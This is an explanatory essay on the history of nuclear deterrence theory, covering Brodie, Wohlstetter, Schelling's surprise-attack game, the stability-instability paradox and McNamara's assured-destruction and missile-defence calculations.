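# Mutual Vulnerability in Nuclear Deterrence Theory

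## What did the atomic bomb change about preventing war?

Nuclear deterrence theory seeks to explain how states with nuclear weapons keep one another from attacking. American strategists developed most of it in the three decades after 1945, with the United States and the Soviet Union in mind. Its central claim is that two nuclear rivals are safest when neither can shield its people from the other's weapons, because neither can then start a war and expect to survive it. This is paradoxical because governments have usually sought safety by shielding their people.

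Suppose two hostile countries, A and B, each have 100 nuclear missiles, and 20 missiles landing on cities would ruin either country. At first B keeps all its missiles in the open on a few bases, where a surprise attack by A would destroy 95. The remaining five would do A terrible harm but not ruin it. A therefore has a *first-strike capability*, the ability to attack first and destroy nearly all of the enemy's means of retaliation. B then moves 40 of its missiles onto submarines that A cannot find. Even if A destroys every missile left on land, B still has 40, twice the number needed to ruin A. B now has a *second-strike force*, meaning weapons that can survive an attack and then retaliate. Strategists call such a force secure when the enemy cannot expect to destroy it.

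*Deterrence* is preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that it would lose more than it gained, and B's submarines give A good reason to believe this. Once A also has submarines, the two countries are in *mutual vulnerability*, meaning each can devastate the other's society and neither can prevent the other from doing so. The better-known term, mutual assured destruction or MAD, came later.

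A's attack on B's missiles would be *counterforce*, aimed at military forces and especially nuclear ones. B's reply against cities and industry would be *countervalue*. *Damage limitation* is anything a country does to reduce the harm it would suffer in a nuclear war, whether by destroying enemy weapons, intercepting them or sheltering people. Suppose A builds interceptors that can stop 30 of B's 40 submarine missiles. Ten would get through, half the number needed to ruin A. A's people are then safer if war comes, but A's government has less reason to avoid one. This is why many deterrence theorists prefer that missiles be well protected and cities exposed.

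### Brodie's argument of 1946

Bernard Brodie was a 35-year-old naval theorist at Yale when the first bomb fell on Hiroshima. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb* (2013), he stopped studying sea power within days and began a book on the new weapon. The economist Jacob Viner had already called the bomb a "war deterrent" in a 1945 conference memorandum, quoted in The New York Review of Books, and Brodie acknowledged a large debt to Viner.

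Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, began with the time needed to destroy a city. He noted that TNT and incendiaries could do this as thoroughly as an atomic bomb, but only through a long campaign, during which the defender could shoot down bombers, mobilise industry and fight on land and sea. Atomic bombs would do the same damage in a day, or perhaps a week or more, and destroy whatever strength lay in the cities before anyone could use it.

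Before the atomic bomb, an air defence that shot down nine aircraft in ten on every raid would have defeated a bombing campaign, because the attacker could not sustain such losses. Brodie expected an atomic attack to involve hundreds of bombs and more likely thousands, and he concluded that a country with such a defence would still lose its cities. By his figures, the United States had 92 cities of 100,000 people or more in 1940, holding about 29 per cent of the population. If 1,000 aircraft attacked with one bomb each and 900 were shot down, 100 bombs would still arrive. Brodie allowed that a city might take as many as ten bombs, so 100 would not necessarily destroy all 92 cities, but the defence would still have failed.

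An essay from the Hoover Institution argues that *The Absolute Weapon*, the book containing Brodie's chapter, generalised from two flimsily built cities that had taken no precautions, and that a 20-kiloton bomb may do little damage to a hardened target. The objection is fair for bunkers but weaker against a claim about cities. Brodie had also considered deep shelters and doubted that anyone could ventilate them.

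If a modest number of bombs is enough, a larger stockpile adds little. Brodie thought it would make "relatively little difference" if one power had more bombs than its opponent, since the power with more would still suffer incalculable destruction. He also reasoned that an aggressor who had to expect retaliation would know that winning would bring it far more physical destruction than Germany had just suffered in defeat. The aggressor would therefore have no victory worth pursuing, even if success were guaranteed.

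Brodie used this reasoning against J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the bomb's design. Oppenheimer had described atomic weapons as weapons "of aggression, of surprise, and of terror". Brodie replied that this was true only if the attacker did not have to fear retaliation, which Oppenheimer had assumed without saying so. An attacker that did have to fear it would gain very little by destroying the other side's cities some hours or days before losing its own. It might evacuate its cities at the moment its bombs fell, but it could not move the factories, and evacuating earlier would warn the victim.

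Retaliation did not have to be certain to deter an attack. A good chance of it was enough, or even the belief that there was a good chance. As Brodie put it, "The prediction is more important than the fact." Roughly, an attack is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds the loss from retaliation multiplied by the probability of retaliation. A government that rates the loss of its cities at a hundred times anything it could win should therefore hold back if that probability is above one in a hundred. Brodie recognized that not every government would reason this way. He thought that irresponsible or desperate men might well rule powerful states again, and hoped at least to convince their generals that aggression would bring heavy losses.

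Governments had always kept armed forces mainly to win wars, but Bernard Brodie concluded of the American military establishment, "From now on its chief purpose must be to avert them."

The retaliatory force had to be unlike any existing one. Brodie wanted it kept apart from the rest of the nation so that nobody could divert it to relief work after an attack. He proposed spreading it over many large reservations, with the bombs and their carriers hidden and, as far as possible, underground. It would have its own communications. Its commander would have authority to act alone once he had established with certainty that atomic bombs were hitting the country, because the supreme command might by then be dead or out of contact. Brodie also saw some value in an atomic-armed fleet that had disappeared into the ocean during a crisis, since an aggressor would not know where it was.

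### What Brodie did not yet believe

Brodie wanted to make the United States less vulnerable, so his essay should not be read as an argument for mutual vulnerability. He rejected schemes to rebuild cities as long ribbons or scattered cells, which some planners priced at $300 billion. A city three miles square might fall to one bomb, and the same city stretched to nine miles by one would fall to three, so rebuilding it would force the attacker to use only two more bombs. He did want to move the industries most needed for atomic war out of the cities, thin out urban populations, and stock the countryside with temporary shelter and food for people who fled. His first reason was to preserve the power to retaliate. His second was to save lives and property, which is damage limitation, and he saw no conflict between the two aims. In the two-country example, the conflict appears only when A's protection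 becomes good enough to blunt B's retaliation, and in 1946 that prospect must have seemed remote.

Brodie was also less confident about peace than his line on averting wars suggests. The bomb might deter a direct attack on a great power without preventing the political crises that usually lead to war. Hitler had made bloodless gains by exploiting other governments' horror of war, and Brodie feared that the bomb would encourage the same sort of blackmail. He expected that once fighting began, the pressure to use atomic weapons would become nearly unbearable. Each side might fear losing its bombs if it waited, and both would fear that the enemy was about to strike first. The industrially weaker side would also be tempted to use the bomb to reduce its opponent's industry to the level of its own.

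### Wohlstetter's correction

By the late 1950s both superpowers had hydrogen bombs, and many politicians and commentators assumed that neither could attack the other. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, a research institute that worked largely for the US Air Force, thought they had overlooked whether a country would still have bombs it could use after being attacked. "To deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it", wrote Wohlstetter (1958) in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. He argued that deterrence required the ability to strike second, which matching the enemy's total of bombers or missiles did not provide.

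Wohlstetter's best-known illustration used a remark by the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that if the Russians had ten thousand missiles and the Americans only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, aggression would still appeal only to a madman. Wohlstetter assumed that the ten bombers were at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand an explosion anywhere outside the bomb crater itself. Even with these advantages, he calculated that any one bomber would have about one chance in a million of surviving.

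The figure is less surprising than it sounds. Ten thousand missiles fired at ten shelters is a thousand per shelter. If the shots are independent, even very poor missiles would reduce a shelter's chance of survival to one in a million, since each would need only about a 1.4 per cent chance of destroying its target (0.986 multiplied by itself a thousand times is roughly one in a million). This assumes that warheads exploding close together would not destroy one another, which might matter a good deal with a thousand aimed at one spot. The example refutes Rovere, who had in effect said that numbers do not matter, but it does not show how exposed the real American force was, because neither country had anything like ten thousand missiles.

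In a 1968 letter to the historian Michael Howard, reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski 2009), Wohlstetter described the bomber force of the mid-1950s. It used about 28 or 29 bases in the continental United States, some of which held around 120 unsheltered bombers and tankers. Most of these bases lay outside the radar cover, which the air force had designed to protect cities and industry. Very few bombers would have been ready to fly in the first six hours after a warning. According to Senate hearings in 1956, bombers flew an average of 31 hours a month, about 4 per cent of the time, although many people believed that a third of the force was always in the air.

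Building more bases was an expensive solution. Wohlstetter estimated that a squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, and that one intercontinental missile costing $16 million might destroy it. After allowing for missiles that failed or missed, he put the attacker's cost advantage at about ten to one.

Surviving a first strike was only one of six requirements he listed for a retaliatory force. He used them to assess the weapons then in service or on order, including the land-based Minuteman missile and the submarine-launched Polaris missile.

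| Hurdle | Difficulties Wohlstetter saw |
|---|---|
| Run steadily in peacetime at a bearable cost | False alarms and accidents, which get worse when scattered or mobile weapons need looser control |
| Survive the attack | Bombers on ground alert do well against other bombers and badly against missiles fired from the sea; sheltered Minuteman and hidden Polaris do better |
| Make the decision to retaliate and communicate it | Jamming and the loss of communication centres, a severe problem for submarines and airborne bombers |
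| Reach enemy territory with enough fuel | Most bombers depend on tankers or on exposed overseas bases |
| Penetrate fighters and anti-aircraft missiles | Small missiles such as Minuteman and Polaris carry few decoys |
| Destroy the target despite shelters and evacuation | Five half-megaton weapons might kill half of an unsheltered city of 900,000; good shelters raise the number to about 60, and deep rock shelters to over a thousand |

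A force has to clear every hurdle, so the losses compound. If 100 bombers start out and 80 per cent get past each of the last five hurdles, about 33 complete the mission. If only 10 per cent survive the initial attack and the other rates stay the same, about four do. Brodie's plan addresses the third hurdle by letting a commander act alone if the government is destroyed, but this requires the looser control that worried Wohlstetter under the first hurdle.

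Wohlstetter's figures also weakened Brodie's claim that no victory could justify the losses. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered. A poorly coordinated retaliation against a warned and sheltered population might kill fewer, and Wohlstetter thought Soviet leaders could count on that in some plausible circumstances. Some readers took his argument as a case for a larger force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a 1959 response, agreed that deterrence depends on what would be left after an attack and concluded that American strength must be "overwhelming". Wohlstetter emphasized how the weapons were based and protected more than the size of the force. Robert McNamara, as secretary of defense, later tried to set a numerical standard for how much surviving force is enough.

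### Was the balance delicate?

Brodie and Wohlstetter disagreed about how much of this Brodie had already seen in 1946. In *The Development of Nuclear Strategy* (1978), Brodie recalled that his 1946 essay had called for extraordinary measures to help the retaliatory force survive a surprise attack. Wohlstetter, in the letter to Howard, maintained that Brodie and Viner had thought of atomic bombs as weapons for destroying cities and had never seriously considered a nuclear attack on the nuclear forces themselves. The 1946 essay partly supports both accounts. Brodie did ask for dispersal and underground storage, but he worried mostly that the force would be lost along with the cities that supplied it, or overrun by invading troops. Thousands of tons of bombs had failed to silence the German V-1 and V-2 launching sites, and he took this as a sign that only occupation could reliably do so, though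 he granted that atomic bombs might make a difference. The essay contains nothing as precise as Wohlstetter's idea of a second strike by a force that has itself been the target of nuclear weapons.

Brodie never accepted that the nuclear balance was delicate. He agreed that Wohlstetter's article had alerted the public to a real weakness in the bomber force. RAND had recommended a concrete shelter for each bomber, and Wohlstetter took the case to the public after the Air Force rejected the idea by comparing it to the Maginot Line. But missiles in underground silos and on submarines arrived soon afterwards, and in Brodie's account the bomber problem passed without anyone solving it. By 1978 he estimated that two or three hundred American land-based missiles would survive even a well-run attack by Soviet missiles much more accurate than those of the day. The United States had another seven to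 eight thousand warheads on submarines and bombers.

Brodie's deeper objection was that a government would not feel compelled to destroy a rival just because it saw that it could. He argued that people shrink from monumental risks and from acts that everyone detests unless they have far more compelling reasons than Wohlstetter had supplied, and he thought an attack without a preceding crisis was nearly impossible. Brodie would have predicted the peace of the following years, but that peace does not settle the dispute, because the Kennedy administration also sped up Minuteman and Polaris, much as Wohlstetter's analysis implied it should.

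Brodie's objection is strongest when applied to an attack out of the blue. Wohlstetter also thought Soviet leaders might see a first strike as less risky than waiting if they were losing a war on their borders, watching revolt spread through their satellites, or expecting an American attack. Thomas Schelling's account of surprise attack started from the last case, in which a government strikes because it fears being struck.

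## Why were retaliatory forces that survive attack thought to calm a crisis?

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two governments that both preferred peace could frighten each other into nuclear war. He compared them to a homeowner who takes a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would be glad for the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

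Two years later, Schelling (1960) reprinted the paper in *The Strategy of Conflict* and added a comparison with the gunfighters of the American West. Either man could kill the other with a revolver, but whoever fired first would probably be the only survivor. Each therefore had reason to draw early and to fear that the other would. If both men were certain to live long enough to fire back with a steady aim, neither would gain by drawing first.

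Strategists use the term *crisis stability* for a situation in which neither side would gain enough by striking first to be tempted to do so in a crisis. Nuclear rivals with equal forces may or may not have it, depending on whether those forces would survive an attack. This is why A, in the earlier example of two countries, can benefit from B's submarines. While B's missiles stood in the open, B might have fired them in a panic rather than lose them.

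### The surprise-attack game

Each side in Schelling's game either attacks or holds back. Peace is worth 1 to both. A side that attacks by surprise gets *h* and its victim gets −*h*, while simultaneous attacks leave both with 0. Schelling first assumed that *h* is less than 1, so both sides prefer peace even to a war they would win. The danger comes from *P*, the chance that the other side attacks although it should not, whether through madness, accident or an unnoticed motive. Both sides know the value of *P*.

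Suppose the rival means to hold back. Attacking it brings *h* if it does hold back and 0 if it attacks after all, which averages (1 − *P*)*h*. Holding back brings 1 if the rival does the same and −*h* if it attacks, which averages (1 − *P*) − *Ph*. Restraint therefore pays when

(1 − *P*) − *Ph* > (1 − *P*)*h*

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives *h* − *Ph*. The *Ph* terms cancel, leaving

*P* < 1 − *h*

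If *h* is 0.5, each side should hold back as long as the chance of an irrational attack is below one half. If *h* is 0.9, so that a successful surprise is worth nearly as much as peace, a chance of just over one in ten makes attacking worthwhile.

An attacker may also fail to achieve surprise. In a footnote, Schelling called the chance of achieving it *Q*, which reduces the expected gain from attacking a peaceful rival to *Qh*. If both sides have the same *Q*, the condition becomes *P* < 1 − *Qh*. With *h* at 0.5, lowering *Q* from 1 to 0.2 raises the tolerable *P* from 0.5 to 0.9. Waiting can be the better choice even when *h* is above 1 and a government would rather win a war than keep the peace. If *h* is 2 and *Q* is 0.2, it should still wait as long as *P* is below 0.6. Schelling was thinking of warning, but a force that survives attack has much the same effect, because an attacker can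 surprise a country that has submarines at sea and still not defeat it.

Being good at surprise can even leave a side worse off. Suppose *h* is 0.5, A never attacks irrationally, and B has a 60 per cent chance of doing so. If A can always achieve surprise, it expects 0.2 from attacking and 0.1 from holding back, so it attacks. B can work this out, so it attacks too, and both end up with 0. If A could not surprise B, attacking would be worth nothing to A, so it would hold back and expect 0.1. Schelling concluded that A should be willing to visibly reduce its own ability to surprise B, or even to pay for B's warning system. He compared this to a distrustful business partner buying the other a second padlock for their shared vault.

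Schelling had expected small fears to reinforce one another until they became large, but in this game they did not. With *h* at 0.5 and a *P* of 0.49 on each side, both hold back. If one side's *P* rises to 0.51, both attack for certain. Below the limit, each side can see that the other has no good reason to attack, so the other's fear does not add to its own.

This result depends on the generous assumption that two sides that both prefer peace will trust each other to recognize this. Mutual attack is also self-confirming in the game, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking (a payoff of 0) than by waiting (−*h*). Schelling thought the assumption modest, but he conceded that it was questionable when peace was only slightly better than a successful surprise attack. In a real crisis, neither government would know *P*. Restraint also does not make peace likely. If *P* is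 0.6 and the limit is 0.9, the other side will still attack six times in ten.

### Nerves and false alarms

Schelling did find a gradual spiral once he stopped assuming that the players choose by calculation. If the homeowner's fright makes him more likely to shoot, and the burglar can see it, each man's nervousness increases the other's. A government that decides by vote might behave similarly even if every member is rational. Its members have different thresholds for attacking, so more of them vote to attack as the danger grows, and on a given day the outcome may depend on who is absent.

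Warning systems can produce the spiral even when neither government is nervous. An air force that requires less evidence before it reacts will catch more real attacks, but it will also mistake more harmless objects, such as seagulls, for bombers. When a government thinks an attack has become more likely, it reasonably lowers its standard of evidence, which makes it more likely to "retaliate" for an attack that never happened. That puts its rival in more danger, so the rival lowers its own standard too.

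Whether this cycle settles down depends on how strongly the two sides react to each other. Suppose each side's chance of a mistaken attack rises by half a percentage point for every point the other's rises. If one side's chance initially rises by one point, the other's reaction causes it to rise by another quarter of a point, then a sixteenth, and so on, for a total approaching 1.33 points. If each side instead adds more than a point for every point the other adds, the successive increases grow. Schelling's general condition for a stable equilibrium was that the product of the two reaction rates be less than one.

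Both sides would be safer if both demanded better evidence of an attack before responding, but neither can see what standard the other has set for its officers. Schelling therefore looked for safeguards that a rival could see, such as the design and basing of weapons. A government whose weapons can survive an attack does not have to act on an ambiguous radar signal, because it can still retaliate if the attack turns out to be real. This is probably the most practical reason to think such forces calm a crisis.

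In *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, Wilson (2019) traced the warning model to Schelling's earlier work as a Keynesian economist, when he drew graphs to test whether national income would settle after a disturbance. According to Wilson, Schelling wrote the 1958 paper in London without knowing about RAND's work on protecting retaliatory forces, and Wohlstetter began writing about stability only after the paper had circulated at RAND. By December, Schelling had moved to RAND and was treating stability and a secure second-strike force as the same thing.

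Wilson concluded that strategists chose the idea of stability to justify policies they already favoured, rather than discovering it in the logic of deterrence. The idea can still be sound whatever its origin, and it is easy to see why protected weapons would reduce the pressure to fire early. But the mathematics was about warning and mistaken attack, and Schelling made the case for protecting weapons mostly in ordinary prose and simple arithmetic.

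### Missiles, submarines and hostages

Some of that arithmetic favours large forces. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the country has 200 missiles, an attacker must destroy half of them, which takes one shot per target, or about 200 missiles. If it has 400, the attacker must destroy three-quarters, which takes two shots per target, or about 800 missiles. If it has 800, the attacker must destroy seven-eighths, which takes three shots per target, or about 2,400 missiles.

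The advantage an attacker needs therefore grows from one to one, to two to one, to three to one. Schelling inferred that a treaty limiting missiles might be safer with a high limit than a low one, because a cheater would have to hide far more missiles before cheating was worthwhile. He did not think this was a strong argument for an arms race. The figures are based on an attacker that fires all its missiles at once, without learning which have missed, and on missiles that carry one warhead each. If each carried three, 800 missiles could deliver the 2,400 warheads needed, so either of two equal forces of 800 could disarm the other by striking first.

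Schelling also compared the balance of terror to an exchange of hostages. Rulers once handed over hostages to make their promises believable. With nuclear missiles, each country's people could serve as hostages at home, because the other side could already reach them. On this view, a country that shields its cities is taking its hostages back, and this idea became important in the later debate over missile defence. But hostages restrain only a ruler who cares what happens to them, and Brodie had already worried about desperate men who might not.

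If cities are hostages, weapons that threaten forces are more dangerous in a crisis than weapons that threaten people, contrary to common intuition. A missile that can ruin a city but is too inaccurate to hit a protected silo gives its owner no reason to fire first, and Schelling called such a weapon "profoundly defensive". An accurate but unprotected missile gives its owner two reasons to fire first, because it can destroy enemy weapons and may not survive to be used later. Most weapons fall in between, as Schelling admitted, and a ban on everything that could damage the other side's forces might leave too little to retaliate with.

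He drew the same conclusion about submarines, arguing that the United States should be reassured if Soviet missile submarines were impossible to detect, and perhaps should not even want to be the only country with such submarines. Soviet leaders who were sure their submarines would survive would have less reason to strike early. The US Navy still had to look for ways to detect submarines in case the Soviet Union found one first, but Americans could hope that the search would fail.

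### Threats that nobody would want to carry out

Secure forces on both sides also weaken some threats. If the Soviet Union could always retaliate, an American president who answered an invasion of West Germany with an all-out nuclear attack would be sacrificing American cities. Soviet leaders might well doubt that any president would do it. The credibility problem is this difficulty of making an opponent believe a threat that would be suicidal to carry out.

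Schelling's answer was "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government that will not start an all-out war deliberately may still make one more likely, for example by sending troops into a disputed area, and then be unable to remove the danger by itself. Schelling described the brink of war as a slope that gets steeper and more slippery, where someone may fall despite trying not to. A person in a rowing boat who threatens to drown both occupants may be believed only after starting to rock the boat.

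The risk has to be real, and Schelling thought it usually would be, because governments do not fully control what they do in a crisis. Their decisions may depend on who is in the room, on faulty information, or on an officer acting with delegated authority.

Suppose both governments count all-out war as a loss of 1,000, while West Berlin is worth 10 to the Americans and 4 to the Soviets. The Americans would not accept a loss of 1,000 to save 10, but they might send a convoy that created a 0.5 per cent risk of war, since the expected loss is only 5. The Soviets would do better to give way than to run the same risk for a gain of 4. If the city were worth 10 to them too, neither side would have reason to give way at that level of risk, and the danger would continue. A risk of 1 per cent a week adds up to about 41 per cent over a year. The method therefore favours whichever side will tolerate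 more risk, which need not be the defender. Schelling recognized that such a threat could become a war of nerves.

### Does nuclear safety make smaller wars likelier?

Schelling himself saw that secure forces might weaken the restraints on limited war. If neither side feared a disarming attack, each could fight or retaliate on a small scale with less worry that the other would mistake it for the start of a larger attack. This might make threats of limited retaliation more credible, but it might also make limited aggression safer. Scholars later called the second possibility the *stability-instability paradox* and associated it with the political scientist Glenn Snyder, who discussed its logic in 1965.

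Kroenig and Trager (2015) model the paradox formally in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*. Either of two states may start a conventional war, and if one does, both decide simultaneously whether to launch nuclear weapons. When one state would gain greatly by launching first, its rival expects it to launch and wants to launch before it does. Both foresee this, so neither starts the conventional war. As second-strike forces improve, the incentive to launch first shrinks, and a dissatisfied state can fight a conventional war without expecting a nuclear one.

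This is one equilibrium of the model. In another, both states would launch after any challenge, so neither makes one. Kroenig and Trager set that equilibrium aside because nuclear powers have fought small conflicts. They also noted that in some other bargaining models, a nuclear advantage makes the stronger side more aggressive and war more likely.

The study's data cover pairs of nuclear-armed states from 1950 to 1992, with one observation per pair per year. Military disputes occurred in 10 per cent of the stable observations and 4 per cent of the unstable ones. The study estimated that moving from instability to stability raised the probability of a dispute by 952 per cent, after adjusting for trade, distance, military strength and other factors.

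The raw difference, a rise in the adjusted probability from 0.05 to 0.5 per cent, deserves more attention than the 952 per cent figure. The confidence intervals run from almost zero to 0.4 per cent and from almost zero to 3.4 per cent, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The disputes include threats and shows of force as well as fighting. More importantly, the main measure counts a pair as stable if each state could deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland. Schelling's two gunfighters would count as stable by this measure, although he used them to illustrate instability. Kroenig and Trager got similar results with measures based on the number of warheads and types of delivery vehicle, but these do not directly show whether the weapons would survive an attack. The study is stronger evidence for a link between longer nuclear reach and more disputes than for the claim that secure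 second-strike forces cause disputes.

In May 2025, India and Pakistan fought after a terrorist attack in Indian-administered Kashmir. According to Belfer Center's *Escalation Gone Meta*, the fighting involved airstrikes, drones, cyberattacks and naval manoeuvres. Modern War Institute's *The Logics of Military Force* used the paradox to explain why such confrontations have not led to a nuclear exchange. The fighting fits the paradox, but it also fits the simpler view that nuclear weapons failed to prevent it and did nothing to encourage it. Scholars have had the same disagreement about the war the two countries fought in Kargil in 1999, a year after their nuclear tests.

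### Berlin and the causes of war

Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, argued that Schelling wanted two incompatible things, a stable nuclear balance and the ability to use nuclear danger for coercion. Gavin's main evidence is a memorandum Schelling wrote in July 1961, when the Soviet Union was demanding that Western forces leave West Berlin. Schelling advised that if the United States used nuclear weapons, the purpose should be to show Soviet leaders that the risk of general war was rising, and that destroying targets was incidental. President Kennedy's national security adviser noted that the paper had made a "deep impression" on him. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, later recalled objecting that if the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six, the Americans would reply with twelve, and eventually somebody would decide to strike first with everything.

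The two aims are not strictly contradictory. In the surprise-attack game, a risky threat raises *P*, and secure forces raise the level *P* can reach before fear alone makes an attack worthwhile. Wilson similarly traced Schelling's confidence to the belief that a stable system could absorb a shock. But a higher *P* is a higher chance of war, and the safer the forces are, the more provocative a government must be to create the same fear. Nitze's objection is therefore serious even if both sides have submarines.

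Gavin also questioned whether fear of surprise had caused many wars. Strategists of the 1950s often had Pearl Harbor in mind, but Japan attacked after a long diplomatic confrontation that both governments knew was likely to end in war. Strategists also believed that mobilization timetables had forced governments into war in 1914, whereas most historians now attribute that war to deliberate political decisions. These cases are a good reason to doubt that weapons alone bring countries to the edge of war. They are weaker evidence about what happens once countries are there, because no government in 1914 or 1941 had to decide within minutes whether to use its main forces or lose them. Schelling's game takes *P* as given, although *P* depends on much of the politics that Gavin considers important.

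The settlement over Berlin supports Gavin's emphasis on politics. By 1963 the United States had promised to keep West Germany from acquiring its own nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union had dropped its demands on West Berlin. The United States still had a large nuclear advantage at the time, so mutual vulnerability cannot have made the agreement possible. Gavin argued that mutual vulnerability might have made the agreement harder to keep. West Germans had to believe that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend them even at the risk of its own cities, and if they stopped believing this, they had a reason to build their own weapons. American governments therefore kept looking for ways to strike Soviet forces first, although Schelling thought this kind of capability was dangerous in a crisis.

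## How much destruction was enough, and why was that expected to slow the arms race?

Robert McNamara, who became US secretary of defense in 1961, at first argued for counterforce, or aiming at Soviet weapons, as a means of damage limitation. McNamara (1962), in his *"No Cities" Speech*, told an audience in Ann Arbor, Michigan, that the main aim in a nuclear war should be to destroy the enemy's forces, not its civilian population. The United States would keep enough weapons in reserve to destroy Soviet cities afterwards, which would give Soviet leaders a strong reason to spare American ones.

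The strategy of targeting Soviet missiles set no limit on how many weapons to buy, because every new missile was another target. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014), McNamara advised President Kennedy in December 1962 to take the stated requirement "and double it and buy it".

He later adopted a goal the country could reach, *assured destruction*, which was the ability to destroy an attacker's society even after absorbing a surprise attack. A force that could do this was large enough to deter, so the United States did not have to match every Soviet missile with one of its own. When both sides have this ability, the situation is called *mutual assured destruction*.

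### Setting the standard

McNamara (1964), in *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, wrote of "intolerable punishment to any industrialized nation". Two of his analysts, Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, later described how this was quantified, and the State Department's Office of the Historian summarised their account in an *Editorial Note*. American forces had to be able to kill 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry.

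The analysts calculated that 100 one-megaton warheads, delivered after a Soviet attack, would kill about 37 million people, or 15 per cent of the Soviet population, and destroy 59 per cent of Soviet industry. With 200 warheads, the figures rose to 21 and 72 per cent. The second hundred added only 6 percentage points to the deaths and 13 to the industrial damage because the first hundred would already have hit the largest cities.

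The population figures closely follow a rule of thumb that Pentagon analysts often used, in which damage grows with the square root of the number of warheads. Under this rule, doubling the number of warheads raises the damage by about 41 per cent, for example from 15 to 21 per cent of the population killed. If the rule held for larger attacks, killing 25 per cent would take roughly 280 warheads, and killing 50 per cent would take more than 1,100.

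A curve like this can show where extra warheads start to add little destruction, but it cannot show how much loss would deter Soviet leaders. Enthoven and Smith called the threshold a "judgment reached by the Secretary of Defense", which the president, Congress and apparently the public had accepted. In 1965 McNamara told Congress that the loss of a quarter to a third of the population and two-thirds of industry would be enough, but by 1968 he had lowered both figures. McNamara (1967), in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, said that 400 delivered weapons would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, which is less industrial damage than his analysts expected from 200.

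The standard was a test for buying forces. It did not decide where American weapons were aimed, and it did not produce a small force. By McNamara's count in 1967, the forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons averaging over a megaton each, about eleven times the 200 in the calculation. In practice, the standard was used to argue that the armed services did not need still more.

### The price of limiting damage

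McNamara also had to decide how much to spend on measures to save American lives if deterrence failed. In 1964 Glenn Kent, an Air Force general working in the Pentagon, led a study of five such measures: shelters, missile defence, bomber defence, anti-submarine forces and strikes on Soviet missiles. Kent (2008), in *Thinking About America's Defense*, recalled that his team shifted money among the five until an extra dollar would save the same number of people whichever one it was spent on. Using this method, the team calculated that it would cost $28 billion to enable 70 per cent of Americans to survive a given Soviet attack.

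The Soviet Union could then enlarge the attack. To keep survival at 70 per cent, the United States would have to spend about $2 for every extra dollar the Soviet Union spent, and at 90 per cent about $6. These ratios depended heavily on how Kent's team priced Soviet weapons. The published study used the official rouble exchange rate, which lowered the figures to $0.80 and $1.70, so at 70 per cent the defender would have spent less than the attacker. Kent's team thought the official rate was misleading, and McNamara saw the higher figures.

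McNamara observed that 70 per cent survival still meant more than 60 million dead. According to Kent, McNamara called this a race the United States would probably not win and proposed a treaty limiting nationwide defences. Kent also remembered that damage limitation disappeared from the Pentagon's stated objectives that year. If so, it had returned by 1966, when McNamara's draft memorandum on strategic forces for 1968 to 1972 listed it as a goal. In that memorandum, he rejected trying to keep American deaths very low regardless of how the Soviet Union responded.

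### The Nike-X calculation

By late 1966 the Soviet Union was building a missile defence around Moscow, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to build an American one called Nike-X. An *anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defence* is a system of radars and interceptors meant to destroy incoming warheads. In Nike-X, long-range Spartan missiles would attack warheads above the atmosphere. Faster Sprint missiles would attack the remaining warheads within it, after the air had separated the lighter decoys from the real warheads.

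The *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* compared two versions of a missile defence. Both had 1,200 Spartan interceptors to cover the whole country. The lighter version added 1,100 Sprint interceptors around 25 cities and would cost about $10 billion to build, while the heavier added 7,300 Sprints around 50 cities and would cost about $19 billion. McNamara estimated American deaths in an all-out war in 1976, first assuming that the Soviet Union did not respond to the defence and then that it added mobile missiles.

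| American programme and Soviet response | US deaths if the Soviets strike first (millions) | US deaths if the US strikes first and the Soviets retaliate (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| No new defence | 100 | 80 |
| Lighter defence, no response | 15 | 15 |
| Heavier defence, no response | 10 | 5 |
| Lighter defence, 200 mobile missiles added | 90 | 75 |
| Heavier defence, 650 mobile missiles added | 75 | 70 |

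McNamara thought the Soviet response would depend on estimates of how many Americans would die in retaliation for an American first strike. If the United States destroyed many Soviet missiles on the ground, its interceptors would only have to stop the rest. Soviet planners who expected their retaliation to kill 5 million Americans instead of 80 million would have good reason to fear an attack.

McNamara concluded that a Soviet response was virtually certain and that American losses would not fall "in any meaningful sense". The second claim was too strong, because by his own figures the heavier defence would still save 25 million lives in a Soviet first strike, even after the Soviet Union had responded to it. But those figures assumed that the system worked well, and no test could show how it would perform against a large attack with decoys, or with its radars blinded by nuclear explosions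 high in the atmosphere. McNamara also expected costs to overrun by 50 to 100 per cent, and thought that pressure to protect more cities would raise the total to about $40 billion over ten years.

The cost of the Soviet response depended on how many Americans Soviet leaders wanted to be able to kill. If 22 million was enough, they could offset the defence by spending $1 for every $4 the United States spent on it. At 33 million they had to spend $1 for every $2, and at 44 million they had to match American spending. Beyond that they had to spend more than the United States, with each American dollar requiring $1.25 at 55 million and about $1.67 at 66 million.

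McNamara's own standard of 20 to 25 per cent, applied to roughly 200 million Americans, comes to 40 to 50 million deaths, which is about where the two sides' costs were equal. His case against the defence therefore depended more on Soviet leaders being determined to pay for a response than on the response being cheap. The ratios are also hard to reconcile with his other estimates. In the earlier memorandum, he estimated that 200 mobile missiles would cost about $10 billion over ten years and 650 about $20 billion. Those sums are close to the cost of building the two defences, yet in the table the missiles restore a threat to at least 70 million people. His staff may have counted costs differently in the two calculations, but the ratios are probably only a rough guide.

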